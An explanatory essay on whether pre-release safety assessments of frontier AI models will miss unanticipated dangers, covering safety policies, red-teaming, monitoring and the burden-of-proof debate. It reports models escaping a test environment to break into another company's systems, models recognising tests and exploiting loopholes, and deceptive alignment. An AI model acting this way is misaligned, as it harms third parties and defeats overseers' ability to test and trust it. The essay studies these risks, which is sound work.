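# Will release assessments of frontier AI models fail in ways nobody anticipated?

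## How frontier models are assessed before release, and what counts as an unanticipated failure

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They are large neural networks that answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before offering a new model to customers, a company carries out a release assessment, which consists of the tests, reviews and sign-off it uses to decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions.

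The harms at issue are severe. A model that explains biology to students might also help someone make a weapon, and a model that repairs software may be able to break into it. Some critics argue that we should expect release assessments to miss dangers nobody thought to test for. Others reply that the critics have to show this, because the same complaint applies to every technology that has been tested. The dispute is hard to judge, partly because "fail" and "nobody anticipated" each have several meanings, and partly because the assessments changed considerably during 2026.

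### What the developers have promised

Developers set out the rules in frontier safety policies, public documents in which a company names the dangers it tests for and commits to certain steps when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The policies were voluntary at first, but GovAI traces their influence on laws in California, New York and the European Union in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In California a large developer that breaks its own published policy now risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that nobody yet knows what would legally count as a violation.

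No developer uses release assessments to certify that a model is harmless. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), OpenAI judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from a model with dangerous abilities. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since July 2026, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports in which it estimates the overall danger from its models and argues whether their benefits justify it. Anthropic also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and declines to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others go on, the least careful developers will set the pace. A model can therefore satisfy Anthropic's own plans while the industry as a whole falls short of what the company thinks safety requires.

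### One model's path to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI prepared for release in the summer of 2026, is a convenient example because no earlier OpenAI model had reached the top of the company's scale.

Assessment starts with a list of dangers, which OpenAI drew up long before Astra existed. The Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. For each area, staff write a threat model (an account of how a system could bring about severe harm) and derive two thresholds from it. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI will not deploy it without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical threshold opens a new path to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In biology, as METR quotes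 the framework, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

Anthropic sets different thresholds. One concerns people with roughly an undergraduate science degree who want chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns well-funded teams that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage the work of the organisation that relies on them. Anthropic will treat a fourth, for automated research, as met if its models could replace its entire research staff at up to five times the cost, or if automated research appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

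All of these lists depend on what their writers could foresee. Google DeepMind says it derives its thresholds from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They scored written promises, which may understate what the staff do. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, already included a process for identifying unknown risks, according to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

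Once the thresholds are set, testers measure what the model can do. An evaluation is a defined test of an ability or a tendency. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing suite of automated evaluations, which staff can run often, and slower "deep dives" by experts, who check that the automated suite measures the right things. Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They might let the model attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, or prompt it to reason step by step. They may also test a version without the usual refusals, since a refusal can hide an ability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from early results that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. After more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it was. Given suitable tools and access, the model could find previously unknown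 security holes and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems, all without human direction.

Anthropic (2026) describes a less clear verdict than that one in the running log of its policy. In February the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research-automation threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Its current policy does not list in detail, in advance, the evaluations that will decide such questions, because the company thinks it cannot write such a list yet.

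Next, testers attack the model's safeguards, a practice known as red-teaming. These safeguards include the training that makes a model refuse, the classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers), and the limits on who gets access. Anthropic has long paid outsiders a bounty for working methods of attack. In October 2026, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reported that the company had met its goal of an in-house method that finds at least as much as all the bounty hunters together. Anthropic had compared an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. OpenAI tested a different defence, which keeps a model's private reasoning from people who want to train a copy. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from OpenAI, reports that automated attackers recovered that reasoning in 54.0% of attempts on average against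 GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Both figures cover only the attacks that OpenAI's own system came up with.

Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do when nobody is trying to misuse it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists some of what the company examined for GPT-6.2: whether agents (models that act through software tools) get around explicit prohibitions, conceal obstacles from users, destroy or expose data, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Staff built most of these fixed tests after someone saw a model misbehave in a particular way. To find failures the tests don't cover, OpenAI also monitors models in real use and uses AI agents to try to provoke misbehaviour. The company acknowledges that it cannot put a model in every possible environment, and a model that recognises a test may act differently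 in it.

Outside organisations also help assess models, and their role grew in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will work with OpenAI's unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, partly to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of behaviour. Apollo's access is limited to a team of six for four months, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of firms but objected that the agreement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. At Anthropic, outside reviewers read the Risk Reports, and since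 April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, has had the power to approve the choice of reviewers.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff then weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, which can range from approving deployment to asking for more tests or stronger protection. The group knows the evidence best, but the company's leadership, which also answers for revenue, decides whether to accept its advice. A committee of the board oversees those decisions.

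At launch the developer publishes a system card, a document that reports the main test results and describes the safeguards. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its deployed models together, with some passages removed for security. Assessment continues after launch, as staff watch for misuse, pay people who find new attacks and reconsider the safeguards if new evidence turns up. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety problems.

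### Training and internal use

Until recently, most assessment effort focused on public release. But a developer's staff use a new model for weeks or months before any customer does, and even during training the model writes and runs code in practice environments. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test, one of them unreleased, had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared this to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were never passengers.

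OpenAI's written rules had covered the earlier stages since 2025 by requiring safeguards during the development of any Critical model. But Astra was the first model the company put in that class, so the requirement had not applied to any model before it. In August 2026 OpenAI extended its requirements to training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated monitors now follow all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all testing in which its more capable models use tools. Staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Guidelines for this kind of training followed on 29 September. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that these do not cover internal or external deployment.

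OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards in three stages from training to deployment. During research, OpenAI relies on containing the model in a closed environment. During internal deployment, it tests alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend) and monitors behaviour closely. At external deployment, it adds protection against large-scale misuse. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that internal deployment carries its own risks, because employees can give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's messaging system, code and infrastructure. It also reports that OpenAI can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Over the course of training, OpenAI also asks for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for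 a stated use.

Anthropic has moved the same way. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes a review before internal deployment. In late November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had raised the standards a model must meet before training starts, and had delayed its next model from November to January to meet them. He wants a law requiring every developer to assess new frontier models before training or internal use, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*.

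These changes make failures harder to count. A test that a developer runs just before release cannot catch harm that a model does during training. Whether that harm counts as a failure of the assessment depends on what the developer had committed to assess at the time.

### What counts as a failure

When something goes wrong with a released model, people tend to say that the assessment failed. Four different things can lie behind the phrase.

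The most important failure here is false clearance, in which assessors judge a model acceptable when its real risk is above the level the developer accepts. This error is hard to see because the outcome may not reveal the risk. If a developer accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of some harm and estimates the chance correctly, the clearance is still sound even if the harm happens. Another developer may mistakenly clear a model that carries a one-in-ten chance, and nine times out of ten no harm will happen to expose the mistake. Outsiders also can't check a verdict against a risk level that the developer never stated. Every company in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining how much risk it tolerates. The companies' policies tend to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them measurably.

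A false alarm is the opposite error, where assessors hold back or restrict a model whose real risk was within the accepted level. When OpenAI decided in August that Astra might be Critical, it applied its strictest controls and left many Astra workloads paused until it could move them to secure systems. If later tests had shown a weaker model, the decision would have been a false alarm that delayed work for weeks. False alarms are even harder to detect than false clearances, because nobody can observe whether an unreleased model would have been harmless in use. They still matter to the argument because a developer could avoid every false clearance by releasing nothing.

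Sometimes the written procedure was adequate but people did not follow it. Anthropic reviewed its own conduct in October 2024 and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques. The company judged the effect on safety minimal. Skipping a step can lead to a false clearance or do no harm. Either way, the remedy is to follow the procedure, and the lapse provides little evidence about dangers the procedure does not cover.

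Finally, a model can do a kind of harm that the process never covered. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with other harms elsewhere. Scope can differ even between two documents from one company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no tracked category for manipulation, but the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties and published in 2026, covers harmful manipulation along with loss of control.

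Developers could define their failures away by drawing an assessment's scope so tightly that it never fails. Whether harm outside the scope counts as a failure of the assessment should therefore depend on why the developer left the danger out. If the developer assigned a class of harm to another team or policy, and the harm occurs, that other process failed. If the assessors left a danger out because they wrongly judged that it could not happen or would not matter, the assessment gave a false clearance.

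### Unanticipated by whom?

A failure can surprise the people who ran the assessment, everyone at their institution, or everyone in the world. An investigator can establish the first by reading the threat models and test plans. Establishing the second requires the institution's internal messages, since a worried engineer may have written a memo that never reached the testers. Nobody can fully establish the third, because that would require searching everything anyone had written or thought.

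It is most workable to define an unanticipated failure as one whose mechanism the people running the assessment had not considered, or had considered and ruled out. The second case stretches the ordinary meaning of "unanticipated", because the assessors did think of the mechanism. But a mechanism they rule out gets no test or safeguard, just like one they never imagined. The term "unknown unknown" is narrower and covers only dangers that nobody anywhere has identified.

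In its August report, Anthropic claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely in its models, citing experience with earlier models, its training methods and its tests. A model with this problem would pursue aims its developers did not intend, across most situations, without their having noticed. Anthropic has already identified this danger, and "unknown" refers to whether a given model has it. The claim that bears on unknown unknowns comes later in the report, where Anthropic writes "Threat modeling is sufficient", asserting that its list of ways for things to go wrong is complete enough.

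Two invented cases test the definition. In the first, an engineer at an electricity company publishes a paper about AI agents that manage power use in factories. She predicts that thousands of copies of one model will react to the same price signal in the same second and bring down the grid. A developer whose policy covers damage to infrastructure tests its model one copy at a time, finds nothing and releases it. The next winter, the grid goes down as she described. If the testers had never seen the paper, they did not anticipate the failure. Someone else at the developer may have, if an employee in sales read the paper and did nothing about it. The engineer clearly did. The failure was therefore unanticipated by the testers but was not an unknown unknown, and the developer could have avoided it by reading more widely.

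This case is hard to judge in hindsight, however, because if enough critics publish warnings, some paper will resemble almost any disaster. A warning as vague as "AI could be bad for the grid" should not count. A fair rule is that a warning counts if a tester could have written a test from it at the time.

In the second case, the developer puts cyberattack at the top of its list of risks and tries for weeks to talk its model into attacking a network. The model always refuses. After release, the model writes routine maintenance notes, which another firm's AI agent reads as commands, and the agent breaks into a hospital's records. Everyone had thought of the danger of a cyberattack, but not of this mechanism. Because the definition depends on the mechanism, the failure was unanticipated by all three standards. Still, the developer's list was not missing a category, and a safeguard aimed at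 the outcome, such as a monitor that looks for intrusions whatever their origin, might have stopped this one.

The hospital case also shows that whether a failure counts as unanticipated depends on how specifically it is described. Either side of the dispute can win by choosing the level of detail, because any accident is new if described finely enough and expected if described only as "the model did something harmful." As with warnings, the right level of detail is the one at which a developer could have built a test or a safeguard.

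### Four versions of the claim

People who say that release assessments will fail in unanticipated ways may mean any of four things.

The weakest version of the claim is that some assessment will eventually miss something. Hardly anyone disputes this, and OpenAI hired outside firms because of it. A serious miss is likely even if each assessment is reliable. If each had only a 1% chance of one, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in a hundred assessments would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This calculation assumes nothing about what the assessors miss, which could be a familiar danger that they measured badly.

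A stronger version of the claim is that assessments will miss a kind of failure nobody had listed. The invented grid failure would not support this, because the engineer had described the danger in print, and neither would the hospital case, because cyberattack was on the list. Supporting it would take a failure that appeared neither on the developer's list nor in the warnings published at the time. The SaferAI study's low scores for seeking out unknown risks make such a failure easier to imagine, but they are not an example of one, since a company can neglect to look for unknown risks when there are none to find.

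The third version adds that this will happen often. Examples cannot establish a rate unless we also know how many assessments took place and how many failures went unnoticed. People who collect incidents tend to record only the failures.

The strongest version is that an unlisted danger will cause severe harm before anyone can correct the mistake. This depends largely on factors outside the assessment, including how quickly staff notice the problem, whether they can withdraw the model, and whether the harm is reversible. A developer that can stop a model in 35 seconds can limit harm more easily than one that has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) for anyone to download. This version does not depend on the third, because a single miss would be enough if it were sufficiently harmful. Conversely, if a developer discovered unlisted problems every month and repaired each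 within a day, that would be good evidence that such misses are frequent but no evidence that any of them will end in catastrophe.

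## The argument that assessments will miss something nobody thought of

The best-known form of this argument comes from a dispute in October 2023, a few weeks after Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy (RSP), the company's name for a frontier safety policy. Some people wanted every developer to stop building larger models. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had been involved in drafting the policy, defended the RSP approach in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), an essay on the online forum LessWrong. He replied that anyone who calls for a pause should say what would end it, and that a good RSP does this by letting a developer build a larger model only after certain tests come out well.

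Joe Collman, one of the commenters, thought that even if a developer showed that its tests worked and covered every problem anyone had thought of, it should also provide strong evidence that there were no other catastrophic problems, including ones current methods could not find. If nobody could estimate this, he wanted development to pause until somebody could. He expected the tests to fall short at some point, for reasons nobody would understand until it happened.

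Hubinger agreed that ordinary tests leave this gap. He and Collman differed over whether a better kind of test could close it, and over what developers should do in the meantime. Nobody in the thread numbered the steps of Collman's argument, but it needs four premises:

1. Developers build tests from problems that someone has already thought of.
2. More capable models bring new kinds of problem.
3. Some of these problems will not show before the model is in use.
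4. Some of them will do serious harm before anyone can correct them.

There is a separate dispute over whether critics must prove these premises or developers must disprove them. The evidence is considerably better for the first three premises than for the last.

### Tests come from problems someone has thought of

To write a test, someone has to choose a task, put the model in a situation and decide what would count as a bad result. Each step requires some idea of what might go wrong. Yet *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. It also reports that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly for frontier systems, because what such a system can do depends on the prompt, the tools it has and the other software it works with.

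In a related discussion of safety policies, a critic compared solving all the known problems to "training on the test set". Developers normally train a model on one set of examples and test it on another that it has never seen. If the test examples leak into the training, the model can score well by memorising the answers, and the score no longer indicates how it will do on anything new. Similarly, if a company finds ten ways in which its model misbehaves, trains the model until all ten stop, and then tests for the same ten, it learns that its fixes work on those ten but very little about whether the model misbehaves in an eleventh way.

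The comparison is a fair comment on what the good score means, but it doesn't show that an eleventh problem exists. The critic also suggested a partial remedy, which is to keep some known problems secret from the people who design the safeguards and test whether the safeguards handle them anyway. Success would be some evidence that the safeguards work beyond the cases they were built for, but the evidence would be limited because somebody had still thought of the secret problems.

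Another commenter, aysja, worried that developers would measure whatever is easy to measure and come to believe that they understood it. In neuroscience, for example, aysja wrote that researchers record reaction times and brain activity while they change the number of green blocks on a screen, and publish the results as findings about attention. Many of them will admit over a beer, according to aysja, that they have little idea what attention is. A system card full of test results could mislead its readers and writers in the same way.

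One reply is that some testing doesn't start from a list. A red team told only to make the model do something bad can find a failure nobody had described. A monitor that looks for an outcome, like the intrusion monitor in the hospital example, can catch a mechanism its designers never imagined.

Hubinger had a different reply for tests of ability. He expected most dangerous abilities to be highly correlated, so that developers could measure a few and get warning of the rest. For instance, a model that knows enough chemistry to be worrying is probably also a strong programmer. Developers can check how strongly the abilities correlate and change course if the correlation is weak. But a commenter pointed out that the correlation may not hold once developers are trying to pass the tests. If a company trains its model to be bad at virology, a low virology score is no longer good evidence about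 the model's chemistry ability. Hubinger himself also noted that abilities that rise together may become dangerous together, leaving little time to respond. This approach also doesn't help developers predict a model's tendencies, because how well a model can break into a computer is weak evidence of whether it will try.

Hubinger hoped to assess models' tendencies with what he called understanding-based evaluations. He believed that developers could already reliably measure what a model is able to do, but that nobody yet knew how to do the same for what it would try to do. So he wanted safety policies to state explicitly that their requirements for models that might be able to seize control from people were still missing, and to add them once the science allowed. To pass an understanding-based evaluation, a developer would have to prove that it understands its model well enough to know if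 anything were wrong, including anything the other tests might miss.

The proof would come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out how a neural network produces its behaviour from the numbers inside it. In an ordinary test, researchers give the model inputs and examine its outputs, so the test covers only the situations that somebody stages. Researchers who could read the whole mechanism might find a harmful part without guessing which situation would set it off. This approach doesn't depend on a list of problems, so it is the right kind of answer to the complaint about training on the test set.

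Hubinger acknowledged in 2023 that he could not say what such an evaluation would consist of. He thought that any measure of understanding written then would be too easy to game. The field had to learn how to tell whether developers understand their models before it could require them to. Critics in the thread suspected that developers would show only that a model looks safe according to the best available tools, which find the kinds of structure that their makers know how to recognise. One commenter suggested that a policy could name three well-known sceptics and accept a test of understanding if two of them approved it. That would make the standard harder to game, although the sceptics would also be judging by what they knew.

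Even a complete understanding of a model would miss some harms, because they depend on the world around it. Another commenter asked whether Europe was "safe" in 1913. A perfect description of any one government that year would not have revealed the danger, which lay in how the governments would react to each other. Millions of AI agents trading and negotiating with each other may also create dangers that can't be found by studying one agent alone.

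The premise therefore holds for the fixed tests developers rely on, with a small exception for whatever open-ended searching happens to find. Developers don't know how much such searching misses, so the exception shouldn't reassure them much. In its August 2026 Risk Report, nearly three years after the debate, Anthropic still based its case against unknown misalignment on experience and testing. Those may be good reasons, but they fall well short of the proof Hubinger had in mind.

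### More capable models bring new kinds of problem

Some problems cannot arise until a model is good enough to cause them. For example, a model that can only write text will not break into a company's network, and a model must be able to tell a test from ordinary use before it can behave better during the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by over 100 experts, reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

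Earlier models did not have this problem, but people had already thought of it. Hubinger's essay stated that a developer would have to rule out deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. A comment below it listed ways a model might interfere with its own training, and predicted that testers would be surprised the first time one of their assumptions proved false. Collman's argument depends on problems that nobody had thought of, and examples of those are much harder to find than examples of problems that are only new in models.

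Chain-of-thought prompting looks like a better example. OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model, in 2020. People later found that such models did better on some arithmetic and logic problems if the prompt led them to write out their reasoning before answering. Researchers at Google named the technique in 2022. It required no change to the model, so anyone who had tested GPT-3 only with plain questions would have underestimated what it could do.

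When Hubinger posted his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum as evhub (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger used this example against him. Krueger argued that new ways of drawing out a model's abilities appear often and unpredictably, and that a model connected to tools and other software may be far more capable than it is alone. Testers can do things outsiders can't, such as retrain the model, he said, but they are competing with the ingenuity of the whole world. Hubinger conceded that he had probably overstated his original claim about reliable testing, but he still thought the problem was fairly small and gave three reasons.

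Hubinger's first reason was that such techniques add little compared with building a larger model, and that chain of thought "is just not that helpful on most tasks". He was wrong about how much improvement was left to find. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements now come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. One of these, letting the model spend more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers, has brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. However, developers now do much of this before release, where testers can see it.

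Hubinger's other two reasons are better. Testers can measure the underlying skills that would make a model more useful inside a larger system, such as noticing and correcting its own errors. And a developer can keep its strongest model in-house, or share it only with a few partners whose software it can inspect. This limits what outsiders can discover, but it doesn't contain the model itself, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

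The example may also be weak evidence that models bring new kinds of danger, because chain of thought made models better at things people were already testing. If a developer cleared a model as too weak to help with biological weapons, and a new prompting method then made it strong enough, the clearance would have been wrong for a reason the testers had not anticipated. But biological weapons would already have been at the top of their list. Stronger evidence would be a technique that created a danger missing from the list, which chain of thought did not do.

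#### Whether growth is smooth enough to forecast

Hubinger's plan allows for surprises as long as they are not too sudden. If abilities grow gradually, a developer can test a model repeatedly during training and stop when the first warning signs appear. It can also limit how much larger each model is than the last one it tested thoroughly. He thought growth needed to be only "marginally continuous" for this to work. Anthropic's first policy put a version of the idea into practice, with tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that also counts better algorithms) or every three months, whichever came sooner. A commenter worried about how much could happen within a fourfold increase. Another complained that the policy did not cover a model that skips a danger level or reaches the next one without showing any sign of it.

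AI capabilities have improved fairly steadily overall. Bengio and colleagues write that by early 2026 AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. But they describe these abilities as "jagged", because leading systems do well on some hard tasks and fail at easier ones. They think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

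Steady improvement can also produce abrupt results. Suppose a cyberattack has twenty steps and a model must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the attack in about 1% of attempts (0.8²⁰). At 90% per step it completes 12% of attacks, at 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. A tester who records only completed attacks sees almost none for a long time and then a rapid rise. Recording the individual steps would have shown gradual progress throughout, from which the tester could have forecast the rise.

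This supports Hubinger's advice to measure the underlying skills. It also shows the limit of that advice, because the tester had to know about the attack to know which steps to measure. Smooth growth makes it easier to forecast how well a model will do at the things on a list, but not what the list is missing.

It seems clear that more capable models bring problems that weaker ones did not have. There is less evidence that they bring problems nobody has thought of, partly because researchers have spent years imagining ways for AI to go wrong and have published many of them. They may have covered everything important, though that would be surprising, and expecting them to have missed something is not the same as having a documented case.

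### Some problems show only in use

Bengio and colleagues say that reliable testing before release has become harder because models recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. They conclude that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. Both behaviours make test results a poor guide to what a model will do in real use. A model that recognises a test may behave more cautiously than it would with a customer, or do worse than it could. A model that exploits a loophole may get a high score without having the skill the test is supposed to measure.

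The paper reviews other people's research. It describes a way dangers "could" get through assessments but doesn't estimate how often this happens. Studies that measure the gap between test results and what happens in use are a better source for that.

Even if a model does not try to deceive anyone, users will put it in situations that testing did not cover. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If each of them had just one conversation a week, a failure that occurred once in ten million conversations would happen about 70 times a week. A test team that ran a hundred thousand conversations would probably never see it. Users also connect models to their own tools, and some users are trying to cause harm.

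An assessment that was accurate when it was made can also become outdated. One commenter imagined a team with a month to find out whether a new model can copy itself to other computers and keep itself running. The model reliably fails, so the company releases it. Other firms then build better tools for moving around the internet, and somebody retrains the model to earn money online. Eventually the model can copy itself and keep itself running.

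A defender could answer that developers can allow for these limits. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 after they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies did not treat an inconclusive test as evidence of safety. Developers also have their staff use a model before customers do, and can offer it to a small group first, so some surprises emerge before the wider release.

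Both are good practice. But a company can only be cautious about an inconclusive test if it thought to run the test. Biological weapons were on the list of dangers to test for, so the company could notice that the result was unclear. Having staff try the model does help with unlisted dangers, although staff are few, know the product well and mostly want it to work. Problems that need an unusual user, a hostile one or a very large number of copies will tend to appear later. This premise has the strongest support of the four.

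### How far the argument gets without serious harm

The four versions of the claim that release assessments will fail don't all need the same premises.

The weakest claim is that some assessment will eventually miss something. This is true if some problems appear only once a model is in use, whether or not anyone had thought of them. A critic can therefore make this claim without mentioning unknown dangers.

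The claim that assessments will miss a kind of failure nobody had listed requires all of the first three premises, and a stricter reading of the second, on which the new problems must be new to people as well as to models. If every one of them had already appeared in a paper, developers could in principle close the gap by reading more, as in the electricity grid example.

The premises don't support any claim about how often unanticipated failures will occur. "Some" is true whether there is one such failure in a decade or one a week.

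The first three premises also do not imply severe harm. Suppose AI agents from two companies negotiate a delivery and misread each other's dates in a way nobody had imagined. The problem came with the ability to negotiate and appeared only in use, so the case fits all three premises. Parcels arrive late for a week until the companies fix the problem, and nobody is seriously hurt.

A critic who argues that catastrophe will follow must also show that the problems nobody had thought of are the ones that do severe harm. Every severe harm could come from a danger already on the list, while the unlisted problems are all minor, like the late parcels. Assessments would then miss unlisted problems, and released models would do serious harm, but the unlisted problems would not be the cause of that harm.

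### Serious harm before anyone can correct it

OpenAI responds to the limits of testing with what it calls iterative deployment. It argues that because nobody can predict in a laboratory all the ways people will use or abuse a model, developers should release models in steps, watch what goes wrong and apply the lessons before releasing a stronger one. Staff can then learn from small failures how to prevent large ones, and governments and the public get time to adapt. A developer that kept everything secret until it had a very powerful model would have to get that model right on the first attempt.

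This is a strong reply, partly because it concedes so much to the critics. OpenAI can agree that tests come from known problems, that new models bring new ones and that some of these appear only in use. It treats this as a reason to release models early, while mistakes still do little harm. But it has to deny that these mistakes will do serious harm before anyone can correct them.

Iterative deployment depends on a weaker model failing in a minor way before a stronger one fails in a major way. That is plausible if abilities grow gradually, which is much the same assumption that Hubinger's plan relies on. In the example of the twenty-step attack, a model that gets 80% of steps right almost never completes an attack, so customers might see nothing worth reporting. A model that gets 99% right usually succeeds. If a developer moves from one to the other in a single release, the small failures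 it was supposed to learn from may never happen.

Developers also have to see failures to learn from them. When a chatbot insults a customer, the company hears about it the same day. If a model helps someone grow a pathogen, the conversation may look like ordinary coursework, and the consequences may appear months later in another country. A model that behaves well when it detects signs of monitoring would be even harder to learn from, because the developer's records would mostly show good behaviour.

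Finally, someone must be able to act on the lesson in time. Being able to halt a model quickly helps, but not if its weights are already public or the harm is done before anyone gives the order. The lesson also has to apply to the next model, and a patch that stops a weak model from misbehaving may not work on a stronger one.

One commenter under Hubinger's essay thought that developers were applying the habits of science to a question of risk. In science, an experiment with an unexpected result is a success, and leads to more research. If a system is dangerous enough, there might be nobody left to do that research. The commenter added that nothing guarantees compelling evidence that a path is fatal before we take it. That's true, but it was equally true of many paths that turned out to be harmless, so we can't use it to decide how worried to be about this one.

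One defender of safety policies argued in a related discussion that clear signs of dangerous ability would probably come before any catastrophe, and that most of the risk lies in failing to manage dangers that are already visible. On this view, Collman was worrying about the wrong failure, because a developer that ignores an obvious warning is a greater threat than one that never receives a warning. But the two worries are compatible, and a company slow to act on visible problems would also be slow to act on surprising ones.

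The Hugging Face break-in provides some evidence for each side. OpenAI tightened its rules for training afterwards, which is how learning from failure is supposed to work. But the harm happened during testing, and iterative deployment is meant to learn from customers' use. It helps less when the first people harmed are not customers.

We can check whether the conditions hold for particular dangers. They seem unlikely to hold for engineered pathogens and for models with published weights, and much more likely for mistakes in customer service. But developers have already listed the dangers that look worst. We can't check whether a danger nobody has identified would start small, be noticed, or be fixed in time. OpenAI is confident that such failures will be correctable and Collman fears that they won't be, but both views go beyond the evidence. The premise about serious harm remains plausible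 but unproven.

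## Who has to prove what

When the evidence can't settle a question, one side has to lose by default. In October 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, defended them in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He said he would welcome criticism that identified concrete ways the policies failed to manage risk. A critic asked whether "an unknown unknown causes a catastrophe" would count. The critic thought this possibility was reason enough to stop either way, unless someone could clearly show that somewhat larger models would help safety research.

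Christiano replied that unknown unknowns were a valid reason for concern, but that nobody could "move the burden of proof by fiat". He said a developer would not stop until people who wanted action had convinced developers and governments that an unknown danger could cause a catastrophe. He doubted that the mere possibility would convince them.

The critic was asking what developers should do while nobody knows whether a model hides a danger, whereas Christiano was mostly asking what would get them to do it. Both questions depend on how likely the danger is. Someone could consistently think a hidden danger is unlikely, want the model held back anyway because the harm would be so great, and expect no government to agree.

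Christiano's own position was close to this. He would have voted for stricter protective measures on any model bigger than Meta's language model LLaMA, but said that he was neither the median voter nor the person in charge. The critic answered that Christiano was one of the most influential people in the field and should try to change minds before settling for a compromise. The critic also predicted that if the rules left out unknown dangers at the start, they would later change only in response to problems that had already appeared.

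### What to believe when a search finds nothing

The philosopher Douglas Walton, in *Burden of Proof* (1988), treated a burden of proof as a rule of discussion that sets how strong an argument each side must produce and allows the discussion to end when neither side can prove its point. On a firing range, for instance, people presume that a gun is loaded until they have checked. They can do this without believing that most of the guns are loaded, because wrongly treating a gun as loaded is much less harmful than wrongly treating it as unloaded.

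The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argue in *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation* (2007) that the burden of proof suits courts better than ordinary arguments. A court has to reach a verdict, so it needs a threshold such as "beyond reasonable doubt" and a rule for who loses if nobody reaches it. Two people who only want to know what is true don't need a threshold, because each can become more or less confident as evidence comes in. If Hahn and Oaksford are right, a critic can't conclude that a model is probably dangerous just because nobody has shown it is safe, and a developer can't conclude that it is probably safe just because nobody has shown it is dangerous.

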